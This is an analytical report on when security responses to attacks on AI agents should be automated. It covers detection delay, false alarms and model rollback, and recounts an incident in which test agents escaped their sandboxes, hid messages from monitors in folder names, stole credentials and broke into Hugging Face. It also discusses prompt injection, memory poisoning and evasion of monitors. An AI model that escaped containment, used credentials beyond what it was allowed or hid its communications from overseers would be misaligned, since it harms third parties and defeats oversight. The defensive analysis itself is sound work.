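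The rule's weakness is that it covers only what its writers foresaw. If the price list had told the agent to email the customer database to a stranger, the rule would not have stopped it. Supporters of immediate action can fairly say that this problem is growing, since CISA reports that attackers with AI agents pursue a greater variety of attack paths. A rule works against more attacks if it blocks the harmful result rather than one way of reaching it. The wholesaler's rule stops a payment to an unconfirmed account whether the attacker used a price list, a stolen password or a forged email.

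### The points in dispute

O'Brien and colleagues left open when a trigger should alert a person and when it should start an automatic correction. The disagreement is partly about values, such as how much inconvenience to innocent customers is acceptable, but much of it depends on five questions of fact.

1. Where does the time go? As the invented figures given earlier illustrate, automating the decision saves a large share of the time only where detection is already fast.

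2. How often are alarms false, and how much harm does a mistaken response do? Immediate action makes sense if alarms are reliable or the measures are cheap. People who want inspection first tend to expect frequent false alarms and expensive mistakes.

3. Can a company really undo an attack by returning to an earlier state? A saved copy helps only if it predates the compromise and includes every part the attacker changed. If it is hard to find a clean copy, someone has to investigate before restoring anything.

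4. Can the company restrict its service narrowly enough? Pre-authorisation depends on measures that stop the attacker and leave most customers alone. If the only control is a switch that turns everything off, few managers will let software use it, and the choice is again between waiting for a person and accepting large disruptions.

5. Can an AI model choose and carry out the response? Fixed rules can't handle an attack that nobody foresaw. A model might, which would strengthen the case for letting software decide on its own, but the attacker may be able to mislead the model as well.

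## Where the time is lost and what the delay costs

A delay matters only if the attack does new harm in the meantime. The amount of harm depends on how fast the attack is growing and what it can reach next.

### How delay turns into harm

In the simplest model of a cascading attack, the number of compromised parts doubles every T minutes. A delay of t minutes then multiplies the number by

2^(t/T)

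The harm done by waiting for a review depends on how fast the attack spreads. If the number of compromised parts doubles every 20 minutes (T = 20), a ten-minute delay leaves 1.4 times as many, a 40-minute delay four times as many and a two-hour delay 64 times as many. If the number doubles every two hours, a ten-minute delay adds about 6% and a two-hour delay doubles it.

Real cascades slow down or stop at boundaries. Suppose an attacker has a password that works on 30 machines. Starting from one machine and doubling every 20 minutes, the attacker controls all 30 after about 98 minutes. Further delay then adds little damage until the attacker finds a way to reach other machines, when growth can start again. Delay cost the wholesaler nothing in the two days before a question triggered the poisoned price list, but a few seconds' delay just before the payment left could have cost it the whole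 sum.

Older research measured delay by the intruder's chance of success. A simple curve comes close to the results of Cohen's 1999 simulation, described earlier:

P(t) = 1 − 0.2^(t/10)

The curve gives the intruder's chance of success for a response time of t hours. The chance is zero for an instant response, 80% at ten hours and 96% at 20, as if the intruder had the same 15% chance of succeeding in every hour left alone. A 40-minute response leaves the intruder a 10% chance, which rises to 66% if the intruder works ten times as fast. The curve rests on three points from a simulation of human intruders, so the exact percentages mean little, but it shows how a tolerable delay becomes too long when attackers work faster.

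Security companies report that intruders are moving faster. CrowdStrike, one of the largest, measures the time between an intruder's first foothold and the move to another machine. It put the average for criminal groups at 48 minutes in 2024 and 29 minutes in 2025, with the fastest case taking 27 seconds. The figures come from intrusions that CrowdStrike itself observed, and the company benefits if customers feel hurried. If the averages are right, a 40-minute decision was just fast enough for the typical intruder in 2024 and too slow in 2025.

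### How a review queue fails

The three reviewers in the earlier example, who each take 15 minutes over an alarm, can clear 12 an hour between them. If alarms arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour and the team can clear μ an hour, the simplest queueing formula gives the average time from an alarm's arrival to the end of its review:

W = 1/(μ − λ)

At ten alarms an hour, the team takes 30 minutes to clear an alarm. At 11.5 an hour it takes two hours, so 15% more alarms make the response take four times as long. If compromised parts double every 20 minutes, the attack grows 2.8-fold in 30 minutes and 64-fold in two hours. At 12 or more alarms an hour, the backlog grows without limit.

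The formula treats the team as one reviewer who spends five minutes on each alarm. For three reviewers who each need 15 minutes per alarm, the averages are slightly longer, at 36 minutes and two hours six minutes. A fourth reviewer would cut the longer average to 21 minutes, and software that safely dismissed 1.5 false alarms an hour would cut it to 36 minutes without any hiring. Automation can therefore also help a team that wants people to make every decision.

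The average delay understates the damage, because long waits do far more harm than short ones prevent. If reviewers clear half of all alarms instantly and the other half after two hours, the instant reviews allow no growth in compromised parts and the slow ones allow 64-fold growth. On average, compromised parts multiply by 32.5, whereas the average delay of one hour would multiply them by eight.

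A team can protect itself by handling the most serious alarms first, as long as their severity ratings are correct. In July 2026, two companies each rated an important warning too low, one before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, and the other during the break-in.

### The warnings at OpenAI

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work so it could measure the models' full ability. The agents ran in sandboxes with no direct access to the internet, but they could fetch software packages through a shared internal server that ran a product called Artifactory and could reach the internet.

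The first signs came from ordinary training. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning the server into a message board. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and some cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's account mentions no security response to these observations.

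On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights on the server and created accounts for themselves. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about port sweeping (probing a network for ways in). Responders traced the activity to the test and found that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

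OpenAI doesn't explain that advice, but one plausible reason is that probing a network looks normal in a hacking test. Knowing the context may have misled the people involved, because it gave them an innocent explanation for activity that had already gone beyond the test. Supporters of human inspection argue that knowledge of context is an advantage people have over software.

The agents kept their access for another week. They installed add-ons that let them run commands on the server, and late on 4 July their traffic made it unavailable. An alarm followed on 5 July, and this time responders found an unauthorised administrator account and the agents' add-ons, which showed that the server was compromised. They took it offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Marius Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, points out that the outage,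 not the alarm of 27 June, finally led to a real investigation.

OpenAI then recovered quickly. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had a rebuilt server online at 01:16 the next morning, about five and a half hours later. They blocked the flaws they had found and removed the password that many agents had shared. But the leaders in charge of detection and response didn't know about the message board or realise why it mattered, although responders had found it on 27 June, eight days earlier.

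On 6 July, agents tried three times to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server, but failed. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and that afternoon they started a new message board, this time hiding messages in folder names. Both the failed attempts and the later access were signs that the problem had survived the repair, which had closed particular routes but left the agents with the same tasks and the same reasons to look for a way out.

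Over the next three days, agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. They found 14 access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users exposed in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed the agents' behaviour without payment from OpenAI. It counts roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated.

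### The break-in and the missed page at Hugging Face

At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, a Hugging Face machine that processes datasets opened a file the agents had prepared and returned its own passwords and keys. The agents posted these on their message board 26 minutes later. They first ran a command on a Hugging Face machine at 16:07. By 17:58 they had results from several machines, and late that evening they found a credential that gave them administrator-level access to a cluster, a group of machines that run as one system.

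The effect of boundaries on this cascade was consistent with the growth model. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an analysis by the consultancy noze, reports that an old configuration error had given one shared credential far too much power over several clusters. Once the agents found that credential, they could immediately cross a boundary that might otherwise have delayed them for hours. OpenAI says the agents went from running code on a single machine to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

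Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses a language model to separate security signals from everyday noise, and that "it was the correlation of those signals that flagged the compromise". But ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a summary by a software company, says that the system did not page the on-call staff because it failed to judge how critical the connected signals were.

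noze gives a slightly different account, in which nobody put the signals together while the attack was running. ZenML's version fits better with Hugging Face's own statement that correlation revealed the compromise. Both summaries agree that the system rated the danger too low. The flag existed, but it did not become an alarm in time.

The weekend may have made this worse. Hugging Face reported that the agents moved through its systems over a weekend. Its disclosure, published on a Thursday, said it had detected and responded to the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests that people noticed on the Monday. The security team then shut down the faulty part of the dataset system and cut off network access. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC that day, nearly 58 hours after keys were taken from the first machine.

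OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July. On Sunday 19 July at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitoring tool detected unusual activity on the package server and raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the active runs at 17:37. While investigating, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two because an intruder had used them. According to the programmer Simon Willison's timeline, which is based on a talk by OpenAI, that request led OpenAI to learn that its agents had carried out the attack.

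### How fast the agents worked

Hugging Face's technical timeline of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), reconstructs the agents' work from logs. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the timeline's start and end times for the roughly 17,600 actions mentioned earlier, which ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Over just under 108 hours, the agents averaged 163 actions an hour, or one every 22 seconds. The true pace was probably higher, because investigators could count only the actions they recovered.

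The work came in bursts. noze gives the number of actions for each day:

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping the sandbox and setting up a base outside it |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for a way in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking into Hugging Face and spreading |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data and trying to keep access |

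The busiest day averaged 320 actions an hour, nearly seven times the rate of the day before. Activity fell while the agents were stuck outside and jumped when they got in, which doesn't look like steady doubling. An hour's delay would therefore have been much less harmful on 10 July than on 11 July.

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions achieved nothing. The few that mattered came hours apart. More than 11 hours passed between the first leak of Hugging Face's keys and the first command on one of its machines, and nearly two more passed before the agents had results from several machines. The agents were slower than the average human criminal in CrowdStrike's figures, although the comparison is loose because the targets differ. A competent team alerted on Saturday morning would have had time to read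 the evidence.

Failed actions still make work for defenders. Suppose the team that clears 12 alarms an hour normally receives 10, and that one agent action in a hundred raises an extra alarm. At the average pace, the agents add 1.6 alarms an hour, and the time to clear each alarm rises from 30 minutes to more than two and a half hours. At the pace of 11 July, they add 3.2 an hour and the backlog keeps growing. Software that groups related signals can prevent this by giving reviewers one case instead of dozens. Hugging Face had such software, so its problem was the severity rating that followed.

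### Which interval each delay belongs to

The incident included at least two compromises at OpenAI, one before the 5 July repair and one after, as well as the compromise at Hugging Face. Their delays fall in different intervals.

| Where and when | Length | Interval | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 26 May to 27 June | 32 days | Flag to alarm | A team noticed odd activity, but OpenAI reports no security response |
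| OpenAI, 27 June to 5 July | 8 days | Alarm to decision | Staff saw no need to stop the run |
| OpenAI, 8 to 19 July | 11½ days | Compromise to alarm | OpenAI reports no alarm about the renewed activity |
| Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Up to 58 hours | Mainly flag to alarm | Software connected the signals but rated them too low |
| OpenAI, 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes | Alarm to containment | Staff investigated before they began stopping the test |

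The eight days after 27 June count as part of the decision interval because staff made no effective decision until 5 July. Their first decision was quick but wrong, and they did not revisit it until the server failed, so a faster way of deciding would not have shortened the delay.

We also can't tell how much of Hugging Face's delay came from slow detection, because the sources don't give the time when its software first connected the signals. If it did so early on Saturday, nearly all the lost time was between the flag and the alarm, whereas a flag late on Sunday would mean that detection itself was slow.

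The 5 hours 34 minutes on 19 July make up only 2% of the time between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and the start of the shutdown, so automating that step would have saved little of that time. But the agents did some of their most serious damage to OpenAI's own systems in those hours, after the alarm. They read 956 stored secrets at 14:43, escaped from their container and gained full control of the underlying machine at 15:59, and created another administrator account at 16:48.

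One of the routes they used dated from the long period without an alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. Horatau blames the cleanup after the first compromise for leaving this material in place. But OpenAI's timeline dates a theft of the server's signing key to 13 July, a week after that cleanup, so the material more likely remained because nobody had yet noticed the second compromise.

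### What automation would have changed

On 27 June, software could have paused the test as soon as the monitoring tool detected the port sweep. The pause would have done little harm, because an internal test has no customers to disrupt and OpenAI could have run it again. Since a hacking test involves probing machines, the software could have allowed an agent to probe its assigned target and paused the run if the agent probed anything else.

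But someone would then have had to decide whether to resume the test. The staff on duty had already seen the evidence and judged it acceptable, so they might have restarted the test within the hour. Pausing the run would also have left the agents' administrator accounts on the server. Automatic action would have given OpenAI time to investigate, but OpenAI also needed a reason to do so.

The restart on 7 July was a different kind of mistake: OpenAI had contained the first compromise but resumed before it understood what the agents had been doing. A faster response on 5 July would not have prevented that, but a condition for restarting might have. For example, OpenAI could have required an explanation of how the agents had communicated, then run a few of them against the rebuilt server under close observation. The agents found a new way out within about a day of the restart, so a two-day trial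 could have exposed it.

OpenAI reports no alarm between 8 and 19 July, so nothing would have triggered an automatic response, and only better detection could have helped. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face if it had been running then.

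A page one day before the breach would probably have prevented it if the team had stopped the test. It might not have prevented everything, because it would have arrived early on 10 July, when agents had already been on the internet for two days. On 9 July they had taken over a customer's program running on Modal, a cloud computing service. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring after studying this incident, so success on the same incident is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next one. Redwood Research's review did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs, so it provides no independent check of the claim.

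At Hugging Face, automatic containment might have failed as the page did, because a rule that acts only on signals rated critical does nothing when software rates them too low. A trigger that did not depend on the overall rating would have had a better chance of working. For example, a machine that prepares dataset previews has no obvious reason to use an administrator credential for other clusters, so software could have blocked that credential on Saturday evening without first identifying the user or their purpose.

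The events of 19 July make the strongest case for immediate automatic action. The alarm was genuine, the activity came from an internal test, and stopping the test would have inconvenienced only researchers. If software had paused all ExploitGym runs at 12:03, or a duty officer had done so by 12:33, the agents would have had no chance to read those 956 secrets. Pausing would have been right even if the officer had been quite unsure what the alarm meant.

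Horatau thinks the main failure lay in the design of OpenAI's test environment, where supposedly isolated agents shared a server, a password and a path to the internet. That weakens the case for putting speed first. If each agent had used its own server and credentials, one escape would have helped only one agent, and the delays of May and June would have done much less harm. Such boundaries also work when nobody has noticed an attack. However, these agents found several flaws that nobody had known about, so OpenAI could not have relied on any single boundary.

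### How the two companies changed their alerting

Hugging Face says that a high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It has also added critical alerts for particular kinds of behaviour and tools that flag access tokens used from unexpected places, according to ZenML. Faster paging addresses the time lost over the weekend, but it doesn't help with a signal that the system still rates as minor, so the other changes matter at least as much. The hosted models that Hugging Face first tried refused to help with forensic work, and it advises other companies to prepare a model they can run themselves.

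OpenAI set two separate 30-minute limits. It aims for its chain-of-thought monitoring to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alarms page someone at any hour. Once the teams have been paged, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive".

The first limit covers the time from flag to alarm, and the second covers the time from alarm to decision. Neither covers the time before monitoring flags anything, which was more than 11 days in July. If both limits are used in full, the agents can work for an hour after detection, long enough for about 163 actions at their average pace or 320 at the pace of 11 July. An hour would have been too long to stop the agents sharing Hugging Face's keys, which took 26 minutes, but it would have ended more than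 ten hours before their first command on a Hugging Face machine.

Under the second limit, when staff are unsure, the test also now stops unless someone has conclusive reason to let it continue. In June, it continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The new rule is close to a pre-authorised action carried out by a person. It would have helped on 19 July, when staff took hours to work out what was happening. It might not have helped on 27 June, because responders who had traced the port sweep to an approved hacking test could have sincerely called it a false positive and let the run continue.

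OpenAI is developing tools to halt every run of a given test or type of agent across the company, which would spare responders from having to find each one. It is also working on a system that ends a test automatically if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. Staff would still get the first chance to judge the evidence.

OpenAI has not said how often the new monitoring pages people about false alarms. A 30-minute limit would disrupt researchers very little if false alarms came once a month, but several a night would keep stopping tests and tempt tired staff to decide that each page is conclusively false.

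## When an alarm is reliable enough to act on without a person

An automatic countermeasure depends on the alarm that triggers it. A monitor that waits for more evidence raises fewer false alarms, but it also gives a real attacker more time.

### Why faster detection brings more false alarms

Suppose a monitor watches an agent's actions one at a time. Reading a file of passwords is more common in attacks than in ordinary work, but a single read proves little. The cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up weak evidence of this kind. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe how it works. For each observation xₙ, the monitor calculates a log-likelihood ratio:

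ℓ(xₙ) = log( f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ) )

Here f₁(xₙ) is the probability of that observation during an attack and f₀(xₙ) is its probability in normal work. The ratio is positive for actions more typical of attacks and negative for actions more typical of normal work. The monitor keeps a running total and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold h:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ))

If reading a password file is four times as common in attacks, each read adds 1.39 to the total. If ordinary edits are 10% less common in attacks, each edit subtracts 0.11, so about 13 edits cancel one read. The total never falls below zero, because otherwise a month of normal work would make it very negative, and an attacker could do a lot before it became positive again.

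With an alarm threshold of h, false alarms come at least e^h observations apart on average, and detecting an attack takes about h/D observations. D is the average value of ℓ during an attack, so it measures how far attack data differ from normal data. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) also reports that the gap between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it.

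| Average gap between false alarms (at least) | Threshold h | Delay if D = 0.05 | Delay if D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 observations | 9.2 | 184 observations | 18 observations |
| 1,000,000 observations | 13.8 | 276 observations | 28 observations |

Making false alarms 100 times rarer therefore lengthens the delay by only half. Suppose D is 0.05 and the agent takes 163 actions an hour, the average pace of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The higher threshold raises the delay from 68 minutes to 102, but false alarms come about once in eight months instead of every two and a half days. The longer delay is worth accepting against a slow attack. But if the number of compromised parts doubles every 20 minutes, more than three times as many will be compromised after the extra 34 minutes.

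False alarms also become more frequent as the number of agents grows. A company that monitors 1,000 such agents could get a false alarm every six hours at the higher threshold and every four minutes at the lower one.

A better test would not remove the trade-off between false alarms and delay. Xie and colleagues report that a slightly modified cumulative-sum test has the shortest possible worst-case delay for any given rate of false alarms. This result assumes that observations are independent and that the defender knows both f₀ and f₁. Defenders rarely know f₁ for a new kind of attack, so their delays will usually be longer.

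A team can detect attacks faster and also reduce false alarms only by increasing D, which requires monitoring a more revealing signal. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector for data theft through an agent's memory, and the detector flagged about 41% of harmless sessions. An agent that recalls a deadline and emails it to colleagues performs the same operations as one that recalls a secret and emails it to a thief. Only the recipient's address differs, and the detector was designed to ignore addresses.

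An attacker can also reduce D by behaving almost normally. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) analyses an attacker who knows the defender's limit on false alarms and stays closer to normal when the limit is stricter. The detection delay can then grow in proportion to the time between false alarms, so making false alarms 100 times rarer can make the delay about 100 times longer.

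An attacker who steals data more slowly may steal more of it before the alarm sounds. Suppose the attacker slightly increases how much an agent sends, and the normal amount varies along a bell curve. Halving the increase divides D by four, so the alarm takes four times as long to sound. The attacker steals half as much per hour during that time, and so takes twice as much in total.

The cumulative-sum test needs several observations, and some attacks provide only one. The wholesaler's payments agent would have lost the money in a single transfer. When a monitor has to judge a single event, the reliability of its alarm depends heavily on how common attacks are.

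### Why most alarms about rare attacks are false

Suppose one event in 10,000 is an attack. A detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events. In a million events there are 100 attacks, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms are true. In general,

P(attack given an alarm) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of events that are attacks, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

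Improving the detection rate to 100% would hardly change the share of alarms that are true, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 9%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes the same point about ordinary computer networks. In its example, two records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion, so even a detector that misses nothing needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true.

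Rare attacks are also a problem for human inspection. If 1% of alarms are true and each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, reviewers spend about 25 hours for every attack they find. Axelsson cites research on industrial control rooms which suggests that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. Intruders have long exploited this by trying to get past alarm systems during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

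### False alarms in monitors of AI agents

Researchers often test detectors on data in which attacks are common. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited 11 evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test examples. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) shows that the share of a prompt injection detector's alarms that are true falls from 89% when one input in ten is an attack to 7% when one in 1,000 is.

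Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls after a session ends. One ranked a random hijacked session above a random harmless one 88% of the time. If 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise 12 false alarms for every true one. Its false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66% when the researchers hid the names of all the tools, as if the agent had switched to unfamiliar ones. Giving agents new tools could therefore make a well-tuned alarm unreliable.

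Monitors built on language models performed better on unfamiliar data, but most of their alarms were still false. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, which uses a language model to check whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. At a 2% attack rate on one benchmark, about 10% of its alarms would be true with an open model and 32% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. On another benchmark, 5% of its alarms would be true with Claude.

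Some prompt-injection detectors raise far more false alarms than others. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) replayed tool calls from two agent benchmarks with no attacker present and passed the results to 15 detectors. Their false-alarm rates ranged from zero to over 90%. Two widely available detectors would have stopped 60% and 69% of the harmless tasks on one benchmark. One of them labeled the message "Password updated." an attack with complete confidence.

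The best detector in Liu's study raised no false alarms on 339 harmless outputs from that benchmark. When Liu set it to allow 1% false alarms, it caught 82% of the attacks there. That is good enough for many measures that do little harm when an alarm is false. But zero false alarms in 339 outputs is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.9%. At that rate, most alarms would be false if one output in 10,000 contained an attack. Liu's attacks also did not adapt to the detector.

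Training a detector on new attacks can increase false alarms. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) retrained a detector on malicious pop-ups that had got past it. The attack success rate against two web agents fell from about 90% to zero, but the false alarm rate on legitimate pop-ups rose from 1% to 39% for one agent and 77% for the other.

False alarms also add up over a task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a 5% false-alarm rate at each step gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent steps. The chance is slightly lower in practice because false alarms tend to cluster in the same tasks. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on agents under pressure from another agent to reveal a secret.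 The probe caught 82% of the leaks before they happened, and 24% of its flags were correct. But stopping an agent at any flag would have interrupted 59% of the sessions in which the agent never gave in.

An alarm threshold may produce more false alarms in use than it did in development. Gao set thresholds that should have limited false alarms to 10%, but they produced 19% to 20% on new tasks. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%, a team needs at least 59 independent harmless cases. The same calculation gives nearly 30,000 cases for a rate of at most one in 10,000. The guarantee holds only while new cases resemble the test cases, so the team may have to repeat the testing if the model or its tools change.

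### When a second detector helps

The earlier detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. If a second, independent detector of the same quality checks each of its alarms, it will confirm about 98 of the 99 real attacks and about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. An alarm from both detectors therefore has about a 50% chance of being a real attack. Agreement from a third independent detector of the same quality would raise that to about 99%.

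Real detectors are rarely independent. They often read the same text, and developers train them on similar examples, so an unusual but harmless file can trigger them all. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms, their agreement raises the probability of an attack only from 1% to about 2%.

Raghav tried pairing the probe with a text monitor that read the same conversation, and stopping an agent only when both flagged it. This discarded some correct warnings, and the best pair caught 9 of 38 leaking sessions, compared with 10 for the probe alone under the same limit on interruptions.

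A second check is more useful if it draws on different evidence from the first. CISA recommends examining outgoing network traffic for departures from a system's normal operations. This could confirm a warning from a detector that reads only text, because a strangely worded document doesn't by itself make an agent contact an unknown server. For the wholesaler, phoning the supplier provides better evidence than having more programs check the same price list.

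### How probable an attack must be

Whether a 1% or 50% chance of attack justifies acting depends on the measure. Let p be the probability of an attack, C the cost of acting wrongly and H the harm prevented by not waiting for a person. Acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, because the measure is a mistake only if there is no attack. Waiting has an expected cost of pH. Acting is better when

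p > C / (C + H)

Suppose waiting for a reviewer would allow $50,000 of harm.

| Measure | Cost if there is no attack | Act without a person if the probability of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one payment | $100 | 0.2% |
| Restrict the service | $2,000 | 4% |
| Roll back the model | $100,000 | 67% |

An alarm with a 1% chance of being true therefore justifies holding a payment. Acting on such alarms would cause about 101 mistaken holds for every attack stopped, costing $10,100 in total, but each attack stopped saves $50,000. Restricting the service on the same evidence would cost about $202,000 per attack stopped. The restriction is justified when two independent detectors agree, and the rollback when a third agrees as well.

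These figures and Raghav's experiments support O'Brien and colleagues' advice to require stronger evidence for more severe measures. In the experiments, a low threshold suited sending an action for review. Raghav needed a much stricter threshold for stopping an agent outright, to limit wrongful stops to about one in 20 harmless sessions. That threshold caught only 26% of the leaking sessions.

H, the harm an attack does before a person responds, depends on how long the wait is. If an attack does $5,000 of harm an hour and nobody will check the alarm for ten hours overnight, H is $50,000 and the threshold for the $2,000 restriction is a 4% chance that the alarm is true. During the day, a reviewer who responds within 40 minutes reduces H to about $3,300, which raises the threshold to 38%. An alarm with a 10% chance of being true should therefore trigger the restriction automatically at night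 but go to a person during the day.

The formula assumes that the measure works. If it stops only half of attacks, H is halved and the overnight threshold for the restriction rises to 7%. The formula also allows only two choices, acting now or waiting for a person. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers policies that set how long to wait before responding to a signal. A short wait can be worthwhile if more evidence will soon arrive.

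Estimating C is difficult because acting on a false alarm can also harm people outside the company. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) warns that automatic response software "may significantly disrupt service delivery" if it acts on regular activity. A medical booking company that counts only its own lost sales, and not the patients who couldn't book an appointment, will act too readily.

A detector's stated confidence is a poor estimate of p. *DriftNet* (2026) describes a detector of hijacked agents that raised 14 false alarms in a test and gave 12 of them a probability above 99%. Several came from routine work such as applying security patches or inspecting logs. Using that confidence as p in the formula would justify even the $100,000 rollback. A safer estimate is the share of similar past alarms that were real, although a company with few past attacks will have little data to calculate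 it from.

### Alarms that attackers set off

An attacker may want the defence to respond. If software suspends a clinic's booking assistant whenever it detects an attack, anyone who can trigger the alarm can close the clinic's bookings.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed that an attacker able to alter users' harmless requests could make the safety filter Llama Guard 3 reject over 97% of them. *From Shield to Target* (2026) found that planted content can also keep a shared safety model so busy that other agents have to wait.

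A more accurate detector doesn't solve this problem. Even when the alarm is true and someone is attacking the clinic, suspending the assistant prevents no harm and does what the attacker wants. H in the formula is therefore zero, which makes the threshold 100%, so software should never take that measure automatically.

An automatic countermeasure works better if it affects the attacker more than the users. Revoking a stolen access token cuts off whoever is using it, but locking an account after failed logins shuts out the account's owner, and anyone who knows the username can cause those failures. A company can also cap the number of accounts that software may suspend in an hour and call a person once the software reaches the cap. An attacker might use up the cap with decoys, so someone has to be available to take over.

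### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

A defensive change can do great damage even without a false alarm. CrowdStrike's security software runs on customers' computers and receives frequent updates about new threats. On 19 July 2024, the company released an update for Windows machines "as part of regular operations", according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). The update crashed the software and caused a widespread outage. Ten days later, about 99% of the affected type of software was back online.

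CrowdStrike had checked the update automatically, but the checking program was faulty. It allowed for 21 inputs, while the software on customers' machines supplied only 20, TechTarget reported. The company had also relied on four earlier updates of the same type, released in March and April, which it said had performed as expected. This was weak evidence, because even if one update in three were faulty, four in a row would work about a fifth of the time.

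CrowdStrike released the update without stages that could have exposed the fault on a few machines first. It has since added them, and TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* (2024) describes them as successive "rings" of customers, each meant to reveal problems before the update goes further.

However, staging delays protection for the machines in later rings. Suppose a company has 10,000 machines and a faulty update costs $100 to repair on each. Releasing such an update everywhere at once would cost $1 million, whereas trying it on 1% of the machines for an hour first would limit the loss to $10,000. If one update in 1,000 is faulty, staging saves an average of $990 per update. It is therefore worthwhile unless an hour's delay would do more than $990 of harm, which is unlikely for a routine update but quite possible when an attack is already spreading.

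## What it takes to roll a model back and keep bad data out

Rolling back a model discards every improvement made since the copy was saved, which is why the earlier example required a 67% chance of attack before software could do it without a person. A rollback can also fail to remove the attack, because the saved copy may already contain the poison or the attacker may have changed something that nobody restored.

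### What has to go back besides the weights

An AI service's behaviour depends on much more than its model's weights, so to be able to undo an attack, a company has to save the weights and at least six other parts of the service, and record which versions ran together.

| Part to save with the weights | What can go wrong if a team restores only the weights |
|---|---|
| Adapters (small sets of extra weights that tune the model for one task) | A poisoned adapter keeps working, and one trained for newer weights may behave oddly with older ones |
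| System prompt | A line that the attacker inserted stays in force |
| Input and output filters | A filter that the attacker weakened still lets harmful requests through |
| Retrieval index | The model retrieves the poisoned document again |
| Agent memory | An agent reads a false note and treats it as fact |
| Tool permissions | An agent keeps access that the attacker gave it |

Dehghantanha sorts attacks on agents partly by where they persist, such as in a session, a retrieval index, a memory, a working folder, an access token or the channel that delivers updates. Restoring the model's weights does not remove an attack from any of these places.

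Traces of an attack can also remain on the server that runs the model, because it saves time by caching calculations for text it has already processed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an audit of agents that had abandoned a line of work. In 25 of 63 cases, leftover cache changed a decision that should have been protected, even though the discarded text no longer appeared in the request. A full rollback therefore also has to clear the cache and the session history.

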